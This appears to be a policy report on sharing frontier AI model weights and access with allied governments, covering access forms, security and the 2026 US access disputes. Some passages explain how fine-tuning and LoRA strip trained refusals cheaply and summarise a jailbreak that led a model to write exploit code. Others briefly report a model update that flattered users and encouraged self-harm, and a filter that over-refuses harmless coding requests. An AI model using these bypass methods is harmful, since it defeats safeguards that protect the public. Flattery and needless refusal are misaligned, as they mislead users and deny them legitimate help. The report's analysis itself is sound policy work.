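# Sharing Frontier AI Model Weights with Allied Governments: Access, Security and Control

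## Model weights and what it means to share them

A frontier AI model is a model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, most of them American, own these models. Governments allied with the United States want to use them, test them and, in some cases, keep copies. To provide a copy, a company would hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, while everyone else depends on someone who has them. The weights are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, which causes most of the difficulty in sharing a model with an ally.

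### How training makes weights and inference uses them

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of small, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Text enters the network as numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, combines the results and passes them to the next layer. The last layer produces an output, such as the next word of a sentence.

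Training sets the weights automatically through repeated correction. The model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and calculates, for every weight, which small change would have reduced it. Each weight w becomes w − η(∂L/∂w), where L is the error and η is a small step size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training shapes the base model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. Much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this stage. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

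Inference means running the trained model to get answers or actions from it. The weights don't change during inference, and the same set can serve every user. But inference has to run on machines that hold the weights, so whoever controls those machines can ordinarily read the questions and answers, and can switch the model off.

### What a copy contains

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. The cloud company Lambda lists them as 96 files totaling about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly four and a half bits per weight, and runs the model on 16 chips. The files would fit on one ordinary hard disk, and a 10-gigabit-per-second network link could move them in about 21 minutes.

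Such a copy is identical to the original. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) described them as the culmination of the computing power, data and improvements in method that go into training. Someone who obtains the weights can skip all of this, but still needs hardware for inference and the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which an engineer can memorise and an outsider might infer from the weights. RAND compared reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with an inference cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). These prices are old, but the gap is still very large. A copy does not include the training data, the training code or the skill of the people who used them, so an ally that receives weights gets one model and no ready means of building its successor.

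The ally also cannot prove that it has returned the weights, as it could with a borrowed machine. Even if the supplier's inspectors watch it delete its copy, they cannot tell whether there is a backup in another building. Ordinary operation creates more copies. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on protecting AI data centres, noted that some weights were still on the laptops of developers' researchers.

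Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, examined public release, where the problem is largest, and concluded that "there is no reliable way" to stop people using and sharing existing copies. They compare two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update of GPT-4o was found to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because that model is open-weight and has over 3 million downloads a month. A supplier that shares weights with one known ally is better placed, since it can ask the ally to delete its copies and inspect the ally's systems, but it cannot get proof that no copy remains.

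### Fine-tuning, safeguards and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It uses the same correction step as the original training but far fewer examples, and it can teach a model a specialism, such as reading radiological images. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. The newer model has the same number of weights, 2.8 trillion, with different values, and it scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams. Fine-tuning is a large part of the appeal of readable weights for an ally, which could adapt a model to its own language, law or classified files without showing any of that material to a foreign company.

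The same procedure can remove a model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen questions and answers, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Refusals that the developer trained into the model take slightly more work to remove. They are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a holder of the weights can collect examples of the model complying with harmful requests and train it on them until the refusals fade.

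Removing the safety training from older models was very cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues did it to Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. Their method, LoRA, leaves each original matrix of weights W unchanged and trains a small correction, the product of two matrices B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many as W.

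The $200 figure does not apply to a frontier model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped to write, observes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. These requirements offer limited protection here, because an allied state has both, and so does any state that might steal the ally's copy.

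Developers have looked for ways to make weights resist tampering. The most promising is to keep dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so that a holder has less to unlock. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. An ally that wants a model for cyber defence could lose abilities it needs, since Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security at all. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only aim to make the process laborious.

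An ally with no hostile intent may still remove or weaken a model's safeguards, and the supplier may never learn of it. A military cyber unit may have lawful reasons to want a model that does not refuse to write attack code. A ministry that fine-tunes on harmless documents may weaken the safeguards without noticing, which Tse and colleagues list among the accident risks of open weights.

Researchers have broken the safeguards of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites this to argue that withholding weights is misdirected. The weakness is real, but a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples, reject the job and delete the resulting model. It can do none of these things once somebody else holds the weights.

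Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training a second model, the "student", on the answers of the first, the "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable students from as few as 1,000 examples. Anyone who can query a model at length can therefore copy some of its abilities, but how much they can copy is uncertain. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation. If that is right, distillation transfers some skills much better than others.

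### The parties and the decision

Any arrangement involves at least four parties. The developer owns the weights and knows most about how the model behaves. The developer's government can permit or forbid a transfer. This report calls these two together the "supplier", although the developer may want a contract that its government would rather block. The allied government wants the model for its ministries, its armed forces or its own safety testers. The data-centre operator runs the machines and may be a separate company, possibly a foreign one even when the data centre is in the allied country. Any organisation that physically holds a copy of the weights is a custodian.

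The supplier can offer access in four forms:

- Outputs-only sharing gives the ally results, such as a list of flaws in its software, and no chance to query the model.
- Hosted access lets the ally send queries to a model that runs on machines the supplier controls.
- A sealed copy runs on the ally's premises, inside equipment meant to stop the ally from reading or copying the weights.
- A full copy gives the ally the weights in readable form, to run, study and retrain.

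The decision is how far down that list to go. More access gives the ally more independence and privacy but reduces the supplier's power to monitor, update and stop the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes this trade-off for open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its account also fits a full copy. According to AISI, people who hold the weights can run the model privately, without sending data back to the provider, and can build on a base that the provider cannot alter or retire. The developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses come to light, control who uses the model and withdraw it.

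Most of these gains and losses come from the same facts. If no one else can switch off an ally's model, the ally can rely on it in a crisis, but no one else can shut it down when it behaves dangerously. Similarly, if the supplier cannot read an ally's queries, they stay private, but the supplier cannot spot abuse in them.

Independence protects a government from a supplier's capacity shortages as well as from political pressure. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A government with its own copy and its own chips does not have to wait for the supplier's capacity, but it does have to maintain the model. A company that hosts a model can repair a flaw for every user at once, whereas the holder of a copy has to install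 the repair itself, if the supplier sends one.

### Sharing with an ally and publishing to everyone

Giving one government a full copy of the weights differs from open release, in which a developer publishes weights for anyone to download. (Open release is also narrower than open source: Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the standard definition requires.) An ally is a known holder that has accepted obligations and stands to lose the next model if it breaks them, whereas anonymous downloaders have little to lose. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. An ally's copy is worth spending money to secure as long as the model is otherwise private, but once a model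 is published, as RAND observed, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies.

Most research on what happens after weights leave their developer concerns open release, and only part of it applies to sharing with an ally. Findings about what a holder can do, such as strip safeguards or run the model unobserved, apply fully to an ally with a complete copy, but findings about uncontrolled spread apply only if that copy is stolen or leaked, which would in effect be an unintended open release.

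Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The same is true of sharing between governments. A supplier can move an ally from hosted access to a full copy later, but it cannot undo that move for that model. This is a reason to start with less access when the ally's needs are still unclear, although the ally might fairly reply that fuller access may never come.

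### Who leads in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models are closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on a common index of general ability on 3 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a level that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. The true gaps may be wider, because closed-model developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

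In cyber security, where government interest is strong, the lag looks longer than Kimi's three months. AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, gives a later estimate for Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

An ally can already have its own copy of a very capable model if it accepts a Chinese one or an older level of ability. An American supplier can add a lead of some months, which shrinks as time passes. An ally that received the weights of Claude Fable 5 at its release in June 2026 would have lost its lead on Raschka's index by 4 November, because by then anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher. Its lead in cyber work would probably have lasted a month or two longer.

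## What allied governments want and the access disputes of 2026

The value of a few months' lead depends on what the ally wants the model for. Officials in 2026 usually asked for "access" without elaborating, but their purposes differ in how new the model must be, how private the queries must stay and how much harm an interruption would do.

### The purposes of access

Network defence drove most of the year's requests. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders most if they get it before attackers do, because they can then repair the flaws first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a model it has not released to the public. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many other developers to have equally capable models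 within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare. It also reported that checking, disclosing and patching flaws now took longer than finding them. For widely used software, an ally therefore mainly needs a list of flaws and enough engineers to act on it. Finding flaws in its own code, such as a tax system or a military network, requires somebody to run the model on that code, and anyone who obtained the results could use them to attack it.

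An agency that wants to search or summarise classified material cares more about who can read its queries than about having the newest model. This question arose even over defensive work, when the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated for Anthropic's model. The terms under discussion included how much access the American company would have to EU systems, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

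Government testers want to learn what a model can do, and how easily its safeguards fail, before its public release. They need it early and in a known configuration, but perhaps only for a few weeks. Nobody has settled how much access is enough. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. RUSI expects testers to need more access as models become more sophisticated.

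Military use could bring an ally into conflict with the developer as well as with the US government. Anthropic went to court after a dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and an allied defence ministry would have to settle the same questions with the company from a weaker position. Offensive hacking is also likely to cause disputes. According to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), US agencies tested Anthropic's model for digital espionage as well as defence. ENISA may use it only for defence.

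Public services, such as answering citizens' letters or helping them with forms, can mostly run on models that anyone can buy. These services have little need for the newest hacking capabilities, but many people notice when one stops.

Assurance of continued access matters for all of these uses, but more for some than others. A testing team that loses access to a model might miss one report, but a ministry that has reorganized its offices around the model cannot quickly return to working without it. Until June 2026, sudden loss of access was mostly a hypothetical worry for governments that used American models.

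### Mythos Preview and the opening of Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted it to the first Glasswing partners. AISI, the British testing institute, was among the first bodies outside the United States to examine the model, but EU institutions got no access. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on. EU institutions could not see those findings either, so part of the complaint was about results that Anthropic could have shared without letting them query the model.

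In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing. The company declined, citing short notice. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that once the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it received access if needed. OpenAI had meanwhile made the EU an offer of its own.

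After a meeting with European Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered ENISA access to its advanced AI security model. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* noted that the EU had to set up a mechanism with suitable security before it could get access, and an ENISA source told Agence Europe that nothing had yet been confirmed.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of countries that includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and India. The new members worked in power, water, healthcare and communications, and many supplied software that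 other organisations use. So the model was to reach allied countries largely through companies, and a government could benefit from the repairs without having an account.

The White House published an executive order on advanced AI on the same day. It provides for the US government to receive a "voluntary" preview of the most capable models before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. RUSI saw the two announcements as conflicting, since Anthropic was widening European access just as the order gave American agencies priority.

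### The suspension of 12 to 30 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 is for Glasswing partners and has fewer of these safeguards.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter citing national security and telling it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.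 The directive was probably the first US export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at the chips that run them.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration.

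Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, but these comparisons are specific enough for others to check, and they suggest that this jailbreak gave an attacker little. The company's concessions about future jailbreaks gave the government a better argument. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. An official who took that seriously might well want to act early. But a jailbreak works equally well for an American, so barring foreigners was a poor way to address the problem.

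On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). These were more than 100 companies and institutions, all American. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

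Anthropic made two kinds of concession. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It also promised US agencies earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, staff to work beside government testers and computing power for their research. It made no comparable promise to foreign partners, saying only that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5. The 18-day suspension therefore ended for the public but not for most of the foreign organisations that had just joined Glasswing. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

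### Evian, Pax Silica and Ankara

On 15 June, three days into the suspension, representatives of several countries raised a "trusted partners" scheme with Lutnick at the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Evian, France. The scheme would let selected countries or companies use the most advanced American models. Three diplomatic sources described the talks to Reuters, whose report ran in The Jerusalem Post as *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The allies argued that better models would strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* said this argument used Washington's own terms. A White House official replied that the president's team was in open communication with its allies and remained committed to addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

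The summit produced no agreement on access. According to RUSI, European leaders met Trump and the heads of the AI companies but did not discuss the directive. When the phrase "trusted partners" appeared in the Commerce Department's decision eleven days after the dinner, it referred to American organisations.

In the second half of June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of critical minerals and other things AI depends on. They joined while the US government was restricting access to the AI that this supply chain supports. Axios described this as part of a broader change in which the White House expects allies to help the United States win the AI race and no longer regards shared values and security interests as enough. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments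 had decided to join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could get it and find their own substitutes for the rest.

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc, drawing on reporting by Politico, expected the formal proceedings to barely mention access to models, although the issue preoccupied European delegations. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued before the meeting that allies could have every capability their adversaries had, provided they moved first. This made the timing of access a military concern, because an ally that waits while an adversary obtains a similar model loses time it could have spent repairing its systems.

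### Who approves access

The US government was also taking a larger part in decisions that developers had previously made alone. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

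Citing CNBC's sources, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, needed government approval. The White House disputed this and called participation voluntary. An official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

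Both accounts may be accurate, if incomplete. A company can be legally free to refuse a request and still comply because it has seen the Commerce Department switch off a competitor's best product with one letter. The distinction matters to an ally because a formal licensing system would let it apply and perhaps contest the decision, whereas an informal understanding between the White House and a company would let it do neither.

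In early August, officials told a handful of technology companies that the US government would not publish its new framework for reviewing advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Allied governments trying to plan around American reviews could not find out what triggers a review or how long one takes.

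ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it, five months after Anthropic's first announcement and more than three months after the offer. The US order explains only part of the delay. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also describes months of wrangling over the nature and scope of the access.

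ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with the long wait for Mythos, though the cases are not quite comparable because Anthropic has never put Mythos 5 on general release. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, and the test results could vary with the safeguards in place.

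### The dispute over British testing

Britain had the best access of any ally, but no legal right to it. Leading developers had voluntarily let AISI test their models before release. In the weeks before Fable 5 came out, AISI, the US government and other bodies tried to break the model's safeguards.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". This was the second time in a month that Anthropic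 had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

It is unclear how far Anthropic was acting on instructions. Politico described a request that the company appeared to be following, while *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes an order that prompted it to restrict the model. ENISA had not received Mythos 5.1 either, and its exclusion became known about two weeks before the news of the White House request. The request may have predated the reporting, or Anthropic may already have been confining its most capable models to Americans under the summer's informal arrangements.

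On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its restriction on AISI, so American developers could again give AISI early access for safety testing. Butcher credits private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the change. In December AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so it has access to a leading American model, but the published results do not show whether its testers had the model before release.

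At the end of 2026, allied governments have some access to frontier models, but it is uneven. Anyone abroad can buy the public models. Britain's testers have apparently regained access, and ENISA has had Mythos 5 for defensive work since September, but not the newer version. Much of this access depends on a company's goodwill and the White House's consent, and the British case shows how quickly that consent can be withdrawn or restored. Butcher reports that the British government also plans to use frontier AI to defend Whitehall departments against cyberattack. Losing access for a few weeks would do more damage there than in a test laboratory.

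### Washington's reasons and the allies' objections

US officials have given several reasons for restricting access, and some are strong. *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026) attributes the administration's aggressive oversight to fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile states could misuse powerful models. Each additional user adds an account that a hostile service might take over. Officials also could not assume that developers were keeping the models themselves safe. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing them.

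A senior official said in September that another reason was to make sure US systems are secure before American companies share a model with partners. During a government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours. Until such flaws are fixed, anyone with the model may be able to find them too, including an ally whose network an enemy has penetrated. A government in that position has good reason to want a head start. The official also said that the developers were American companies and that the United States had applied this policy to every new frontier model.

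Trump has also framed access as a question of what allies contribute. He told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially", and he criticised Britain for leaving North Sea energy untapped. This argument is about politics rather than security, but allies still have to answer it because it implies that they must earn access.

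The allies don't generally deny that the models are dangerous, but they object that their own systems have the same flaws as American ones. If American agencies spend two months patching before anyone else gets access, a European power grid running similar software is exposed for those two months unless the Americans share what they find. The argument for reviewing models first therefore supports a short delay much better than an open-ended one, and it is weaker still if the US government is slow to share the resulting repairs. It also fits poorly with restricting AISI, whose testers had been looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards alongside the Americans, because delaying them deprives the US government of a capable second opinion.

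Secrecy is the other main complaint. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access, but asks who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and what recourse an excluded party has. It contrasts the classified threshold in the US executive order with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out the Commission's powers to demand information and evaluate models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in designing the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The EU also wants consultation and sent a delegation to Washington to arrange a technology dialogue, but Regnier insisted that the EU's legislation was "not up for negotiation".

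### Open-weight and national models as fallbacks

An ally that distrusts one American company can turn to another. While the EU waited for Mythos, it had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model from OpenAI. A second supplier protects against a developer's reluctance or a failed negotiation, but not against the US government, which has restricted both companies.

Open-weight models offer more protection, because nobody can switch off a copy already running on the ally's own machines. The new American review also excludes them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). RUSI expects restrictions on closed models to push more countries towards open ones, many of them Chinese. A policy meant to keep capability away from China could therefore enlarge the market for Chinese AI. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei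 markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

How well this fallback works depends on the purpose. A model some months behind the frontier may be good enough for drafting letters or analysing secret documents on an isolated network. Anthropic's finding about Kimi K2.7 and the Amazon report suggests that such a model can also do routine defensive work. But RUSI judges that closed models keep their advantage in the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw, which is the ability allied governments were pressing hardest for in 2026. A safety tester who needs to examine an unreleased American model cannot use another model instead.

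The supply of open-weight models is not guaranteed either. Beijing has drafted its own export controls, the subject of *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Controls could not recall weights that an ally has already downloaded, but they could cut off later models, and the ally's copy would fall further behind each month. An ally that chooses open-weight models should therefore store the weights of any model it depends on and not base its plans on the next release.

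National models are the remaining option. British defence companies, including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, have announced plans to design what they call the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission's technological sovereignty package includes support for AI tools developed in the EU and a proposed law to expand its cloud and computing infrastructure. RUSI lists Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, Sarvam in South Asia and Falcon in the Middle East as other examples.

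RUSI doubts that such projects can bring full independence. They can give a government a model that suits its languages and that no foreign official can withdraw, and they train the engineers it would need to run other developers' weights. Matching the frontier is much harder because it is expensive and the leading developers keep improving their models. An ally that wants the newest cyber model this year will still have to ask an American company, and through it the White House. If it is refused, a national model could at least keep its essential services running.

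## The forms of access, from outputs to a full copy

An allied government that asks for a frontier model could receive anything from a written warning about its own software to a disk that holds the weights. The choice affects who can read the government's questions, whether it can adapt the model, and whether the model still works if a cable fails or an agreement breaks down. Hosted access has two rows in the table below because the supplier can run its machines at home or in a data centre in the ally's country, and some entries depend on the location. "Keys" are the cryptographic keys that unlock stored weights. The entries describe the usual arrangement, but a contract can change several of them, especially those on logs and retraining.

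| Form | Who holds the weights and keys | Who can see the ally's queries | Who keeps logs | Who installs updates | Can the ally retrain the model? | After a loss of connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Developer | The ally sends none, but a request for a check shows what worries it | Developer | Developer | No | Earlier results stay useful, but no new ones arrive |
| Hosted in the supplier's country | Developer or its cloud company | The host | The host; the ally can also record its own use | The host, when it chooses | Only through a fine-tuning service | The model stops at once |
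| Hosted on the ally's soil | Supplier's operators, inside the ally's territory | The operators, unless the hardware prevents it | The operators, perhaps on local disks | The operators, often remotely | Only through a fine-tuning service | Local use may continue, but remote upkeep stops |
| Sealed copy | Weights on the ally's premises; the supplier controls the keys | The ally, and perhaps supplier staff on site | Usually the ally, with whatever reports the contract gives the supplier | Supplier or cleared staff, who bring them in | Only as far as the seal allows | The model runs on, unless a licence or key expires |
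| Full copy | The ally holds both | Only the ally | The ally, if it wants logs | The ally, if the supplier sends any | Yes | No effect, though the model ages |

### Findings without the model

In December 2026 Britain learned of an important AI discovery without, as far as is publicly known, using the models that made it. Researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had made such discoveries, but named no algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) also urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to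 move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, and told them to remove several older methods.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to identify the algorithms and said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA".

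For this purpose a briefing may well be enough. Whichever algorithms are weak, Britain can replace them with the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, without needing either company's model. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. Most of the remaining work is to find and replace old encryption in government and industrial systems.

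Timing is a harder problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how long American agencies knew before British ones did. Both companies have also brought forward their switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The difference may be justified, since a country has far more old equipment than an AI company. But an ally that has the conclusion without the mathematics behind it will struggle to judge whether its own deadline is too late. How much of the mathematics the NCSC received is not public.

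An ally can ask for evidence along with a finding, and it doesn't need the model to check that evidence. Its engineers need a demonstration that triggers the software flaw, and its mathematicians need the argument for a cryptographic weakness. But a working demonstration is also most of what an attacker needs, so the supplier will want to know who in the allied government will see it.

Much of the benefit of a cyber model reaches allies through ordinary software updates. The Irish *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model* describes major technology vendors using the model to find and patch flaws in products that critical infrastructure depends on worldwide. Software that only one government uses doesn't benefit this way, and asking for it to be checked would reveal both the code and the concern that prompted the request.

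### Hosted access and the privacy of queries

Nearly all users of closed frontier models rely on hosted access from the supplier's country. An ally that buys this service gets new versions and fixes without owning specialised chips. It also depends on the supplier's permission from day to day, as the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Permission for one model may not carry over to the next. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials were to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

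Encryption protects a query on its way to the data centre but does not normally hide it from the host, because the model can only work on decrypted text. Some chips can process data in protected memory that the machine's administrator cannot read. An ally using these chips has to trust their design and the software running on them instead of the administrator.

Even a host that never reads a query learns something from the pattern of use. If a defence ministry submits ten times more requests than usual on a Sunday night, the host may guess that something has happened. The kind of file a user uploads can show which systems a government runs. Intelligence agencies have long studied who communicates with whom, and how often, for much the same reason.

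Contracts usually deal with part of this problem. A host may promise not to train on a customer's queries, or to delete them after a set period. These promises are valuable because they restrict how the host uses the queries, but the host is still technically able to read them. A legal order may also override the promises. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even when the data are stored abroad.

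A separate installation is a common compromise. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes how the American nuclear weapons laboratory set up its own instance of ChatGPT in its own section of Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of buying an ordinary corporate licence. Staff could use it for sensitive questions, but only for unclassified ones. Sandia was dealing with companies from its own country, so an allied government has at least as much reason to keep classified material out of such a system.

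The supplier has a fair reason to want some access to the queries, because the first sign of a hijacked account may be in the logs. The ally could keep the full logs, run detection software that both sides have agreed on, and send the supplier only the alerts. This would require the ally to report alerts honestly and the supplier to accept missing some abuse it would have caught by reading everything.

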